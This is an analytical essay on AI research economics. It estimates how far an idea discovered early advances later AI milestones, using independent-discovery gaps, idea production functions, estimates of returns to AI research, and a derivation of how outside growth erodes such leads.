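Recent AI results have unusually precise release dates, but their discovery dates are harder to find. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, but it did not publish the details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It released the finished version, R1, and published its method on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview.

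DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, and such news can greatly raise a rival's hazard. Without it, DeepSeek would probably have taken longer than ten weeks to follow. But DeepSeek already had a start, having published work on reinforcement learning for mathematical problems in February 2024. OpenAI's private lead was also longer than its public one. Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, and if that project led to o1, OpenAI was about a year ahead of DeepSeek's preview.

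The closest parallel to Bell and Gray came in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood since around 2000, held that the logic problem 3-SAT can't be solved in less than exponential time. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October, according to The New York Times in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic also published one, and said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

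Claude therefore had the algorithm before OpenAI's release could have revealed it. OpenAI's system must have found its proof some time before the release, so if Anthropic was first, it was by less than ten days. OpenAI may equally have been first. After 25 years without a refutation, two so close together suggest that the hazard jumped once models became good enough, as it does when an idea ripens. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, but they had already heard the news, so their dates can't be used to estimate how long the discovery would otherwise have taken.

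Anthropic's enzyme discovery shows how hard it has become to establish that two discoveries are independent. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

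If Anthropic is right, the two discoveries were independent, and Copenhagen made its discovery first although Anthropic was first to announce. If the earlier work somehow influenced the search, there was only one discovery. The same doubt will arise whenever rival laboratories use the same AI system.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the exception to these short gaps. Players of AI Dungeon were getting GPT-3 to reason step by step in mid-2020, but Google researchers didn't publish the paper that made the method standard until January 2022. Whether they found the method independently or learned of it indirectly, the field took about eighteen months to adopt something that anyone with access to the model could have tested in an afternoon.

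| Idea | Earlier date | Later date | Gap | Was the later group unaware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Mid-2020 | January 2022 | About 18 months | Unclear |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | November 2024 | 10 weeks | No |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 16 October 2026 | By 26 October 2026 | Under 10 days if Anthropic was first | Probably |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | Disputed |

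The three gaps with numbers average about seven months, but that average leaves out ideas that nobody else was found to have duplicated. Including one of these, the 29 months that Christiano's critic counted without a rival RLHF system, raises the estimate to between sixteen and seventeen months per duplicate. Even if these cases were a random sample and every idea had the same hazard of duplication, three duplicates in about fifty months would fit a true average anywhere from six months to more than six years.

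These cases aren't a random sample either, since people remember them because they were famous or disputed. For AI ideas that several well-equipped labs are already chasing, they support an own advancement of a few days to a few months, or up to a year if a lab keeps its work secret. For ideas that few people think to try, one to two years is plausible, but we can't set an upper limit because nobody has counted the AI ideas that only one group ever found.

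## Equations for how research produces ideas

The gaps between independent discoveries show how early one idea arrives. How far later milestones move depends on what the rest of the field does with the idea, and economists rarely follow ideas one at a time to find out. They add all the ideas together into a knowledge stock, A, and ask how fast the stock grows for a given amount of research. Their usual equation, an idea production function, is

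dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

The left side is the knowledge that researchers add per unit of time. S is the research input (the people, money and computing power devoted to finding ideas), and θ sets how productive research is overall. The exponents λ and φ determine how the output changes when S and A change, respectively.

Suppose a field starts with one unit of knowledge and one unit of research input, and θ is 0.1 per year. Knowledge then grows at an initial rate of 0.1 units a year, or 10%, whatever the exponents are, because 1 to any power is 1.

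If the research input doubles and λ is 1, the field adds 0.2 units a year instead of 0.1. If λ is 0.4, it adds only 0.13, because 2 to the power of 0.4 is 1.32. A λ below 1 means that researchers get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". Some find the same things, as the losing labs in a race do, and some work has to wait for other work to finish.

The exponent φ likewise sets how the stock of existing ideas affects the production of new ones. If φ is above 0, existing ideas make new ones easier to find, an effect called "standing on shoulders". If φ is below 0, the easy ideas have already been found and each new one takes more work, which is called "fishing out". At φ = 0 the two effects cancel. The table shows how the field above progresses with constant research input.

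| φ | Knowledge added per year once the stock has doubled | Growth rate at that point | Stock after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 11.5% | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.20 | 10% | 148 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 7.1% | 12 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 5% | 6 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 3.3 |
| −2.1 | 0.02 | 1.2% | 2.5 |

At φ = 0.5, old ideas help researchers, who add 41% more knowledge a year once the stock of knowledge has doubled. The growth rate of the stock still falls, because the stock is 100% larger. The growth rate stays constant only at φ = 1.

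Many papers therefore write the equation in terms of the growth rate. Dividing both sides by A gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ S^λ A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

This β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which is the best-known attempt to measure it. They count ideas as getting harder to find whenever β is above 0, which is true for every φ below 1. Ideas in a field can therefore get harder to find even while its researchers stand on the shoulders of earlier ones.

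### Does growth need more and more researchers?

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) sets both λ and φ to 1. The growth rate is then θS, so a constant number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate.

The second prediction fits the record badly. In US data from Bloom and his co-authors, research input grew by about 5% a year from 1948 to 2014, or more than 25-fold in all. Under Romer's equation, productivity growth should have risen by the same factor, but it averaged 1.4% a year.

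Jones had already made this objection in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), and his remedy was to let φ be below 1. The growth rate θ S^λ A^(−β) then stays constant only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, that condition is λ × (growth of S) = β × (growth of A), which rearranges to

growth of A / growth of S = λ/β = r

Economists call r the return to research. It is the number of times the stock of knowledge doubles each time research input doubles. If r is 0.32 and research input grows by 5% a year, knowledge grows by 1.6% a year. If research input grows by only 1% a year, knowledge growth gradually falls to 0.32%. If research input doesn't grow, knowledge still accumulates, but its growth rate falls towards zero, as in the table's lower rows.

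Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's equation to AI and sort the possibilities in the same way, by the value of φ. With constant research input, progress fizzles out if φ is below 1, continues exponentially if φ is exactly 1, and accelerates if φ is above 1. They call φ = 1 a knife-edge, and the historical studies they cite, for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, find φ below 1.

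### When more people mean more ideas

Romer and Jones modeled modern economies with professional researchers. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) applies a similar equation to all of human history and treats everyone as a potential inventor.

Kremer begins by assuming that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea regardless of population size, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has it. With population P as the research input and λ = φ = 1, technology grows at the rate θP.

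The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. On a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^α, with α below 1 because each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A × P^(α−1). Before modern times, Kremer supposes, population rose until income per person fell to subsistence, m. Setting the two equal gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, P is proportional to A cubed, so technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology, or

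growth rate of P = θP/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population on a finite date. In Kremer's model, people choose smaller families once they grow rich, which ends this acceleration.

He tested this on estimates of world population from a million BC to 1990. The population growth rate rose roughly in line with population, by about half a percentage point a year for each extra billion people, until the second half of the twentieth century, when it fell, as the model predicts once incomes rise. The data are a weakness, because estimates for prehistory are little more than informed guesses, and two series that both climb for a million years will correlate whatever the cause.

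Kremer's other test compares regions that lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If people everywhere started with similar technology, the regions with the most people should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, when Europeans were renewing contact, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Flinders Island had none, because its people had died out. The ranking matches Kremer's prediction, except that Tasmania's density was probably no lower than Australia's. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

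Growth can accelerate in Kremer's model even if φ isn't 1. The same algebra makes population growth proportional to P raised to the power λ − β(1−α), so growth speeds up as long as that power is positive. Bloom and his co-authors' central estimate of β for the modern American economy is 3.1 when λ is 1. With α at two thirds, the power is −0.03, so growth doesn't accelerate. Either the exponents were different for most of history, or a stock measured by farm output isn't comparable with one measured by modern productivity.

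### What the American economy can tell us

Bloom and his co-authors estimated β at 3.1 by assuming that λ is 1 and comparing how far growth per researcher had fallen with how far productivity had risen over the same period. If growth per researcher drops to an eighth while productivity doubles, β is 3, because 2⁻³ = 1/8. With a β of 3.1, φ is −2.1 and the return r is about 0.32, so doubling research raises productivity by about a quarter.

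The estimate of φ depends on λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, uses a λ of 3/4 with a β of 2.4. This gives almost the same return, 0.31, but a φ of −1.4 instead of −2.1.

We can't tell from the American data which pair is right. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refitted the data with a version of the equation that allows for random ups and downs. The best fit was a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, so 66 years of data hold about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent years would. The ratio λ/β was about 0.25, with a much smaller standard error of 0.06, but only after discarding the simulated cases in which more research made progress slower.

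Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research input affected productivity, and couldn't rule out that it had no effect (p = 0.13, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Evidence that more researchers made America more productive therefore has to come from elsewhere. They suspect that economists are counting the wrong research, since the input series is spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, and they don't argue that research was useless.

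Other economists have estimated the exponents separately with different data, and Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira have pooled the results in two meta-analyses. According to Erdil and colleagues' summary, a larger stock of ideas brings only weakly diminishing returns, which suggests that φ is a little below 1, far above −2.1. Extra research input brings fairly strong diminishing returns, so λ is well below 1.

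Part of the difference may come from units. Some studies measure new ideas by counting patents and others by productivity, and the exponents depend on the measure. Suppose a program comes to need a quarter of the computation it once did. One team records a fourfold gain, while another uses the square root of that gain as its index and records a doubling. From the same data, the second team will find a β twice as large and an r half as large. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology has no natural units, so β means nothing until somebody chooses a scale. Returns of 0.32 for an economy and 1.3 for software therefore don't show that software research is four times as fruitful.

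Returns to computer chip research have been high despite what sounds like severe fishing out. Bloom and his co-authors found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density grew by about 35% a year over some four decades while research input grew by about 7%, so r is around 5, meaning that each doubling of research input produced about five doublings of density.

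### Software and its one good dataset

Software suits these equations better because researchers can measure its efficiency directly, as the computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers regularly publish tests of its strength. They measured research input as the number of batches of trial games that contributors ran each day on the project's testing platform, and used the program's rating to work out how much less computation each version needed.

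The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83, all with standard errors small enough for the estimates to be useful. So φ is about 0.52, which means that Stockfish's developers benefit from earlier progress, but not enough to keep up the pace without more effort. Here the effect of research input was statistically significant.

The usual shortcut, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of input, would have given a very different answer. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted return. The shortcut works only when the growth rate of A is steady. The ratio overstates r when progress is slowing down and understates it when progress is speeding up. With the fitted exponents, a 23% yearly rise in testing would eventually support efficiency growth of only 19% a year, so Stockfish was still growing faster than its long-run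 rate because of a fast start.

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, measured over four to twenty-one years. They used the number of people publishing on each subject as the input, and a statistical method that starts from very loose assumptions and narrows them with that one rate. The central estimates of the returns run from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and three of the four ranges include 1.

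*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy from the research group Epoch AI, takes its settings from this work. It reads the software results as a typical return of 1.25 and rounds Stockfish's λ to 0.4, which makes β 0.32. (*GATE* writes φ for this quantity, so its "φ" of 0.32 is a φ of 0.68 in the notation used by Jones.)

*GATE*, however, measures research input in money and assumes that extra money buys proportionally less extra research labour. It therefore multiplies λ by 0.35, to get 0.14, and leaves β unchanged. (One table in the paper gives the default as 0.0625, but the text derives 0.14 and uses it to set θ.) The return to a doubling of software spending is then 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, about a third of the starting value of 1.25. For hardware, the same λ with a β of 0.077 gives 1.8, down from 5.2. A return to research quoted from this literature is therefore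 ambiguous unless it is clear whether the input is people or dollars.

### Estimates for AI research itself

Since 2025 several researchers have estimated r for AI alone. They want to know whether it exceeds 1, because if it does, AI systems that did all the research could in principle keep speeding up progress without more staff or chips.

| Field | Estimate by | Return r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
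| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
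| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from Ho and Whitfill's figures that diminishing returns would probably not prevent such an acceleration. They note that this finding rests on limited data and stylised assumptions.

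Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate of r is lower, at about 1.07. He divides the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold, or 0.92) by the logarithm of annual staff growth at the leading labs (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86). The efficiency figure pools four estimates that disagree widely. The one closest to what he wants to measure is the fall in the computation that a finished model needs to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Using that estimate alone would give an r of 1.36. When he allowed for the uncertainty in both growth rates, r was above 1 in 56% of his simulations.

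Cunningham and colleagues get a return of about 1 by a simpler route. They assume that training efficiency and research input each tripled every year. The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure, for which they list a wide range of published estimates. With the same growth in research input, the 1.5-fold yearly efficiency growth that one study found for small models would give a return of 0.37. A 2026 estimate of tenfold growth, which covers the whole process of building a model, would give 2.1.

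The choice of input matters almost as much. Tadepalli counts only staff, but labs also spend heavily on computing power for experiments. Suppose a third of research spending goes to people and the rest to computing power that grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips. Total research input then grows faster than staff, and Tadepalli's return falls from 1.07 to 0.85. Research input has also become harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, a change that a headcount doesn't capture.

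So we can't say whether the return r for AI software is above or below 1. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that r is within a factor of two or three of 1.

### One idea inside a total

Even if we knew r precisely, we could not work out the pass-through from one early idea, because it also depends on φ, which determines how long a one-off gain keeps the field ahead. Suppose λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.2 in another. Then r is 1 in both, so the two fields grow equally fast if their research inputs grow equally fast, but φ is 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The studies of AI estimate r by dividing growth rates, which leaves φ undetermined. There is a usable φ for Stockfish, but that is one chess program.

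The equation also treats all units of knowledge as interchangeable. Tadepalli gives removing duplicated text from training data as an example of an easy gain that AI researchers have already used up. If that and a new neural network design each save 10% of the computation, both add the same amount to A, and the equation predicts the same future after either. In practice, researchers may build on the new design for years and do no further work on removing duplicates.

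A single large idea made Stockfish's efficiency jump in 2020, when its developers began to judge chess positions with a small neural network. Erdil and colleagues had to use a random distribution that allows sudden jumps, because a normal distribution would have fitted badly. In their model, the jump is an unusually lucky draw. The model can't estimate how many later improvements depended on the neural network, or how soon another developer would have added one.

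Treating research input S as a single number also hides differences between researchers, because it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Merton's view that one scientist of genius equals many lesser ones has the same implication. If an early idea came from someone whom no number of other researchers could replace, an average over all researchers will understate how long the field would otherwise have waited for it.

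Finally, these studies may count some effects of computing power as ideas. Researchers usually infer A from the improvement in AI systems that extra computation doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative, in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough computing power to use it. Measured efficiency would then rise as computing power grew, and an algorithm found two years early wouldn't help until developers had that much. One side in the dispute over chain-of-thought prompting made the same claim about that technique, and a curve fitted to the whole field can't show which side was right.

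## When a one-off gain brings every later milestone forward equally

Suppose the knowledge stock jumps, on one day, to the level it would otherwise have reached two months later. A curve fitted to a whole field can't follow a single idea through it, but we can use the growth equation to work out whether milestones five or ten years away also come two months sooner. That depends on outside growth, which is the growth in research output that would occur even if the knowledge stock stayed constant.

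### Deriving the time gained

Let F(A, t) be the knowledge that researchers add per unit of time. It can depend on the stock A and also on the date t, for example because new computing power arrives on a fixed schedule. The baseline follows

dA/dt = F(A, t)

Now add a small gain δ to the stock. The time gained, τ, is how long the baseline field would take to find the same amount:

τ = δ/F

A gain of 12 units equals two months of progress in a field that adds 6 units a month. Both δ and F change over time, so we need to know how fast each one grows.

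The second history has a stock of A + δ, so it adds knowledge at a rate of F(A + δ, t). For a small gain, that is F plus δ × ∂F/∂A, where ∂F/∂A is the change in F when the stock rises by one unit and the date stays the same. Subtracting the baseline's rate leaves the growth of the gap:

dδ/dt = δ × ∂F/∂A

The baseline's own pace changes for two reasons. Its stock grows, at the speed F, and the date moves on:

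dF/dt = F × ∂F/∂A + ∂F/∂t

The proportional growth of a ratio is the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom. For τ = δ/F, this gives

(dτ/dt)/τ = ∂F/∂A − [∂F/∂A + (∂F/∂t)/F]

The two ∂F/∂A terms cancel, which leaves

dτ/dt = −τ × (∂F/∂t)/F

The fraction on the right is the rate of outside growth. The time gained shrinks at that rate, stays constant if there is no outside growth, and grows if outside conditions get worse.

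The cancelled terms include every effect of existing knowledge on new research. If old ideas make new ones easier to find, the knowledge gap between the two histories widens. But the baseline also speeds up as its stock of knowledge grows, so it takes no longer than before to cover the wider gap.

### A field that depends only on its own stock

If the number of researchers is constant, nothing in F depends on the date, so every later milestone moves forward by the same interval. The second history is now where the baseline will be in two months. Because it faces the same conditions at each level, it reaches every later level two months early. This is a pure shift, and it holds for large gains as well as small ones.

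We can check this with the field from the last section, which starts with one unit of knowledge and adds 0.1 units a year. A gain of 0.01 units equals about five weeks of progress. The table gives the second history's lead ten years later, for three values of φ.

| φ | Level gap after ten years | Lead as a share of the stock | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 1% | Five weeks |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.5% | Five weeks |
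| −1 | 0.006 | 0.3% | Five weeks |

In the last row, where new ideas get harder to find, the level gap shrinks by almost half, but the lead is still five weeks. Christiano argues that early gains use up easy improvements and so slow later progress. In this equation, the history with the early gain does slow down sooner, because it reaches the harder ideas sooner. The baseline slows in the same way five weeks later, so the lead doesn't change. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't produce a low pass-through. Christiano's conclusion also requires either outside growth or a different model of how ideas relate to one another.

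A one-off gain can produce a pure shift even when research input grows. In Kremer's model of human history, the number of potential inventors rises enormously, but technology alone determines how many people the land can feed. The growth of technology therefore depends on its current level and not on the date, so a gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, even though growth is faster than exponential.

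Suppose the model's population would become infinite in 1,000 years, and a new crop raises the number of people the land can support by 10%. The remaining time falls to 1,000/1.1, or 909 years, and every later population level arrives the same 91 years sooner. If the 10% gain comes 500 years later, it brings later levels forward by only 45 years, because the population's percentage growth rate will have doubled by then. In an accelerating field, an early gain of a given percentage therefore saves more time than a late one.

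Kremer also considers a more realistic version in which population takes time to respond to technology. A jump in knowledge at first gives the field better ideas but no more people, so part of the lead disappears before the population catches up. Suppose research output is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number moves towards the level that knowledge can support at a rate equal to the field's growth rate. A two-month jump in knowledge eventually becomes a lasting lead of about forty days. The pass-through is two thirds for every distant milestone, without any outside growth.

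### Research input on its own schedule

In the idea production function, F is θ S^λ A^φ. If S grows on a schedule that ignores the state of knowledge, outside growth is λ times the growth rate of S. The solution for the time gained is

τ later = τ at the start × (S at the start / S later)^λ

So a milestone's pass-through depends on how much research input has grown by then, and on λ. The exponent φ doesn't appear.

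Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip sales don't measure research input, since much of that computing power serves customers, but their growth is close to the 2.4-fold growth in staff that Tadepalli used for the leading labs. We can take 0.75 for λ, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses for researchers across the economy.

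Outside growth then raises research output by a factor of 2.5^0.75, or 1.99, in one year. A two-month gain therefore halves about every year, to one month after one year, two weeks after two, and two days after five.

The result is sensitive to λ, which nobody has measured well for AI. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish was 0.39.

| λ | Time for the gain to halve | Left of 61 days after one year | After two years | After five years |
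|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 24 days | 10 days | 15 hours |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 31 days | 15 days | 2 days |
| 0.4 | 23 months | 42 days | 29 days | 10 days |
| 0.2 | 3.8 years | 51 days | 42 days | 24 days |

A low λ makes a gain last longer because a field that gets little out of extra researchers or chips also can't use them to catch up.

The two fields at the end of the last section had the same return to research, r = 1, but they would lose a gain at different speeds because λ was 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If research input grows 2.5-fold a year, the gain halves every nine months in the first field and every 3.8 years in the second. The fields also had different values of φ, but knowing φ helps only when λ is unknown. In a steadily growing field, outside growth equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of the stock, so φ and the pace of progress are enough to work out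 how fast a gain fades.

Measurements of how fast ideas get harder to find can also be used to estimate how fast a gain in time shrinks. In a field that grows steadily with λ equal to 1, growth per researcher falls exactly as fast as research input rises, so growth per researcher and a gain in time have the same half-life. The 2017 version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues puts that half-life at 13 years for the American economy and ten years for Moore's law. If the number of chip researchers had grown on a fixed schedule, a two-month gain in chip density in 1975 would still have been worth a month in 1985. AI's half-life is much shorter, at one year, because its research input has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. If research input had grown at that rate, a two-month gain from January of that year would have shrunk to sixteen days by December.

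Delays also shrink, by the same arithmetic. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI lab whose computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so this outside growth doubles it every year. Research also gets ten times faster over the modelled period because the lab's own AI systems improve and help with the work.

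In that model, a lab that pauses loses a fixed amount of research capacity, which it must make up before it reaches any later milestone. It makes this up faster as new chips arrive, so later milestones are delayed less. If the lab pauses for a year at the start, the next milestone comes a year late, but by Gan's formula the last one, due in month 18, comes only 5.2 months late. The formula holds for any pattern of self-improvement, because the help from the lab's own systems depends on how capable they are and not on the date. A gain works the same way, except that it reduces the capacity the lab needs to reach each later milestone.

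Outside input can also shrink, for example if investors lose interest or a government restricts computing power. Suppose research input falls by 20% a year and λ is 0.75. A two-month gain then amounts to 2.4 months after one year and 4.6 months after five, because the slowing baseline takes increasingly long to catch up. All future research in the baseline adds up to only about six years' work at today's pace. The baseline never reaches a milestone slightly further off than that, but with a two-month gain the field can reach it about two decades from now.

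### How much of the growth comes from outside

The two-day and two-month answers for a milestone five years away assume the same history of research input but different reasons for its growth. If chip factories and universities would have produced the same number of chips and researchers whatever AI could do, all the growth is outside growth, and the two-day answer applies. If labs received more chips only because their systems had improved, research input follows the stock, as population does in Kremer's model, and the two-month gain is permanent.

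The truth is presumably between the two. Suppose research input grows 2.5-fold a year but would grow only 1.6-fold without progress in AI. A two-month gain then halves every two years, leaving eleven days after five years.

Past data can't easily separate these cases, because the knowledge stock and research input have risen together. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research grew so quickly because chips have so many uses and demand for better ones grew very fast. Some of that demand must have come from earlier progress in chips, and this part of the growth would have come sooner if the progress had. But rising incomes and the growth of other industries also raised demand, and a better chip in 1975 would have done little to speed those up.

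Gan assumes that computing power grows regardless of AI progress, and lists this among the model's limitations. The assumption is reasonable over 18 months, since power stations and chip factories take years to build, but much weaker over a decade. The formula therefore probably overstates how much a gain fades for distant milestones.

### A lasting change in the rate

Some discoveries, such as a better tool for running experiments, make research permanently more productive. The equation represents this as a rise in θ and a one-off gain as a rise in A.

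With constant research input, a 1% rise in θ lets the field cover five years of baseline progress in 5/1.01 years, whatever the value of φ. A milestone five years away arrives 18 days sooner, and one ten years away arrives 36 days sooner. This is a true speedup because the lead grows for as long as the higher rate lasts.

Outside growth limits even this kind of lead. Gan gives the arrival dates for a lab that works at a constant fraction of its full research speed, and the same formula works for a small increase:

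new date = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γ × old date) − 1)/1.01]

Here γ is the rate of outside growth, 0.69 a year in the AI example, and dates count from when θ rises. A milestone five years away now arrives five days sooner instead of 18, and for more distant milestones the lead levels off at 5.3 days. In this example, outside growth raises research output by 1% every 5.3 days, so a 1% productivity gain never brings a milestone forward by more than that.

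| Baseline wait for the milestone | Two-month gain, constant input | Two-month gain, input growing 2.5-fold | 1% faster, constant input | 1% faster, input growing 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 months | 1 month | 3.6 days | 2.6 days |
| 2 years | 2 months | 15 days | 7 days | 3.9 days |
| 5 years | 2 months | 2 days | 18 days | 5.1 days |
| 10 years | 2 months | Under 2 hours | 36 days | 5.3 days |

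With constant input, the 1% speedup takes about seventeen years to match the two-month gain. With fast outside growth, it takes less than four years, mainly because the two-month gain has shrunk to almost nothing by then.

A hypothetical case from Ord helps explain the ceiling. He imagines a 1% speed-up arriving at regular intervals, say every month, which makes progress exponential. A second history misses one speed-up but gets all the others on time. Its progress per month is permanently 1% lower, and the gap in level grows without limit. Yet it is never more than one month behind, because each new speed-up brings it to the pace the first history had a month earlier. Whether the missed speed-up counts as a permanent loss of speed or a delay of at most a month therefore depends on whether one measures progress per month or compares dates.

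An idea produces a lead that keeps growing only if it changes how fast research input grows, not just its level. If a discovery permanently raised the growth of research input from 2.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year, a milestone five years away would arrive 54 days sooner and one ten years away 128 days sooner.

### Conjecture's curve

Conjecture claimed in a 2023 post that making small advances slightly earlier can have large effects later. It argued that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until the current line of research runs out, so raising the curve "even a little, early on" matters a great deal. It illustrated this with two invented curves of AI capability, one starting slightly above the other. The higher curve reached the line marking the first "lethal" AI much sooner.

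The derivation supports half of this. Under exponential growth, the gap in capability does keep growing, but any given level of capability arrives earlier only by the time the initial gain would have taken at the normal growth rate.

Critics in the comments on Conjecture's post made the same point from the graph. One estimated that the "small" increase equalled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Another noted that the higher curve was about double the lower one where it met the line, so if both had the same doubling time, the small step was a full doubling at once. A jump that brings the date forward from fifteen years to ten must contain five years of progress. For an exponential, the first critic's rule was to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress now, and ignore any compounding after that. That time is τ = δ/F, and the derivation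 shows that the rule works for any curve without outside growth.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave the example of a discovery that brings $2 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, compounding at 20% a year. After ten years, the discovery has added far more than $2 billion, and more than it would have if it had come later. Both statements are correct. Suppose the field has $20 billion, also growing at 20% a year. The extra $2 billion puts it six months ahead. After ten years it has $136 billion instead of $124 billion, but it is still only six months ahead. If the discovery comes five years later, when the field already has $50 billion, the same sum puts it less than three months ahead. A fixed amount moves the field further ahead when the field is small, which is a good reason to take early work seriously.

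The stronger claim also fails on an S-curve. Consider a field that at first doubles every year, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling of 100 units. If it starts at 1 unit with a two-month lead, the level gap is 0.12 units at first, 2.9 units halfway up and 0.11 units near the top, but the lead in time stays at two months. The time gap is also constant in Kremer's model, which is hyperbolic, meaning that growth accelerates towards infinity. One commenter had guessed that a hyperbolic model might make the gap grow.

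Conjecture's conclusion would be right if the early step changed something besides the stock. The step might be a tool that makes all later research more productive, or it might attract researchers and money that would not otherwise have come. In Conjecture's example, the $2 billion matters more if it persuades other investors to raise their investment every year. A step taken just before research input starts to shrink would also bring later milestones forward by more time. Each of these is an extra assumption about the discovery or the field, and a compounding curve is not evidence for any of them.

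### One stock for all knowledge

So far the gain has been a jump in the field's whole stock of knowledge. A single idea is only one part of that stock, so getting it eighteen months early moves the field forward by much less than eighteen months. If the idea makes AI systems 5% better and the field doubles every year, it is equivalent to 26 days of progress. In a model without outside growth, its early arrival could bring later milestones forward by at most those 26 days, unless it also changes the growth rate. The same kind of estimate applies to Conjecture's claim that the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting "drastically slowed" progress. Public knowledge of the technique may have been delayed by years, but this set the field back only by the time it would have needed to get an equal improvement some other way.

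Because the equation treats all knowledge as one quantity, a gain in one area brings milestones forward in every area. If a cheaper way to train image generators added ten days' worth of progress to the total, a robotics milestone would arrive ten days earlier.

The assumption matters most eighteen months after the early discovery, when the baseline's researchers find the same idea. The 26-day lead survives only if researchers in the other history used the time they saved to find something else of equal value. The equation assumes they did, because it includes only the amount researchers add, regardless of which ideas they find. If they had nothing else to find, or if other people were going to find the remaining ideas on the same dates anyway, the two histories would contain the same knowledge from that day on.

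## Limited pools of ideas, where only the early one moves

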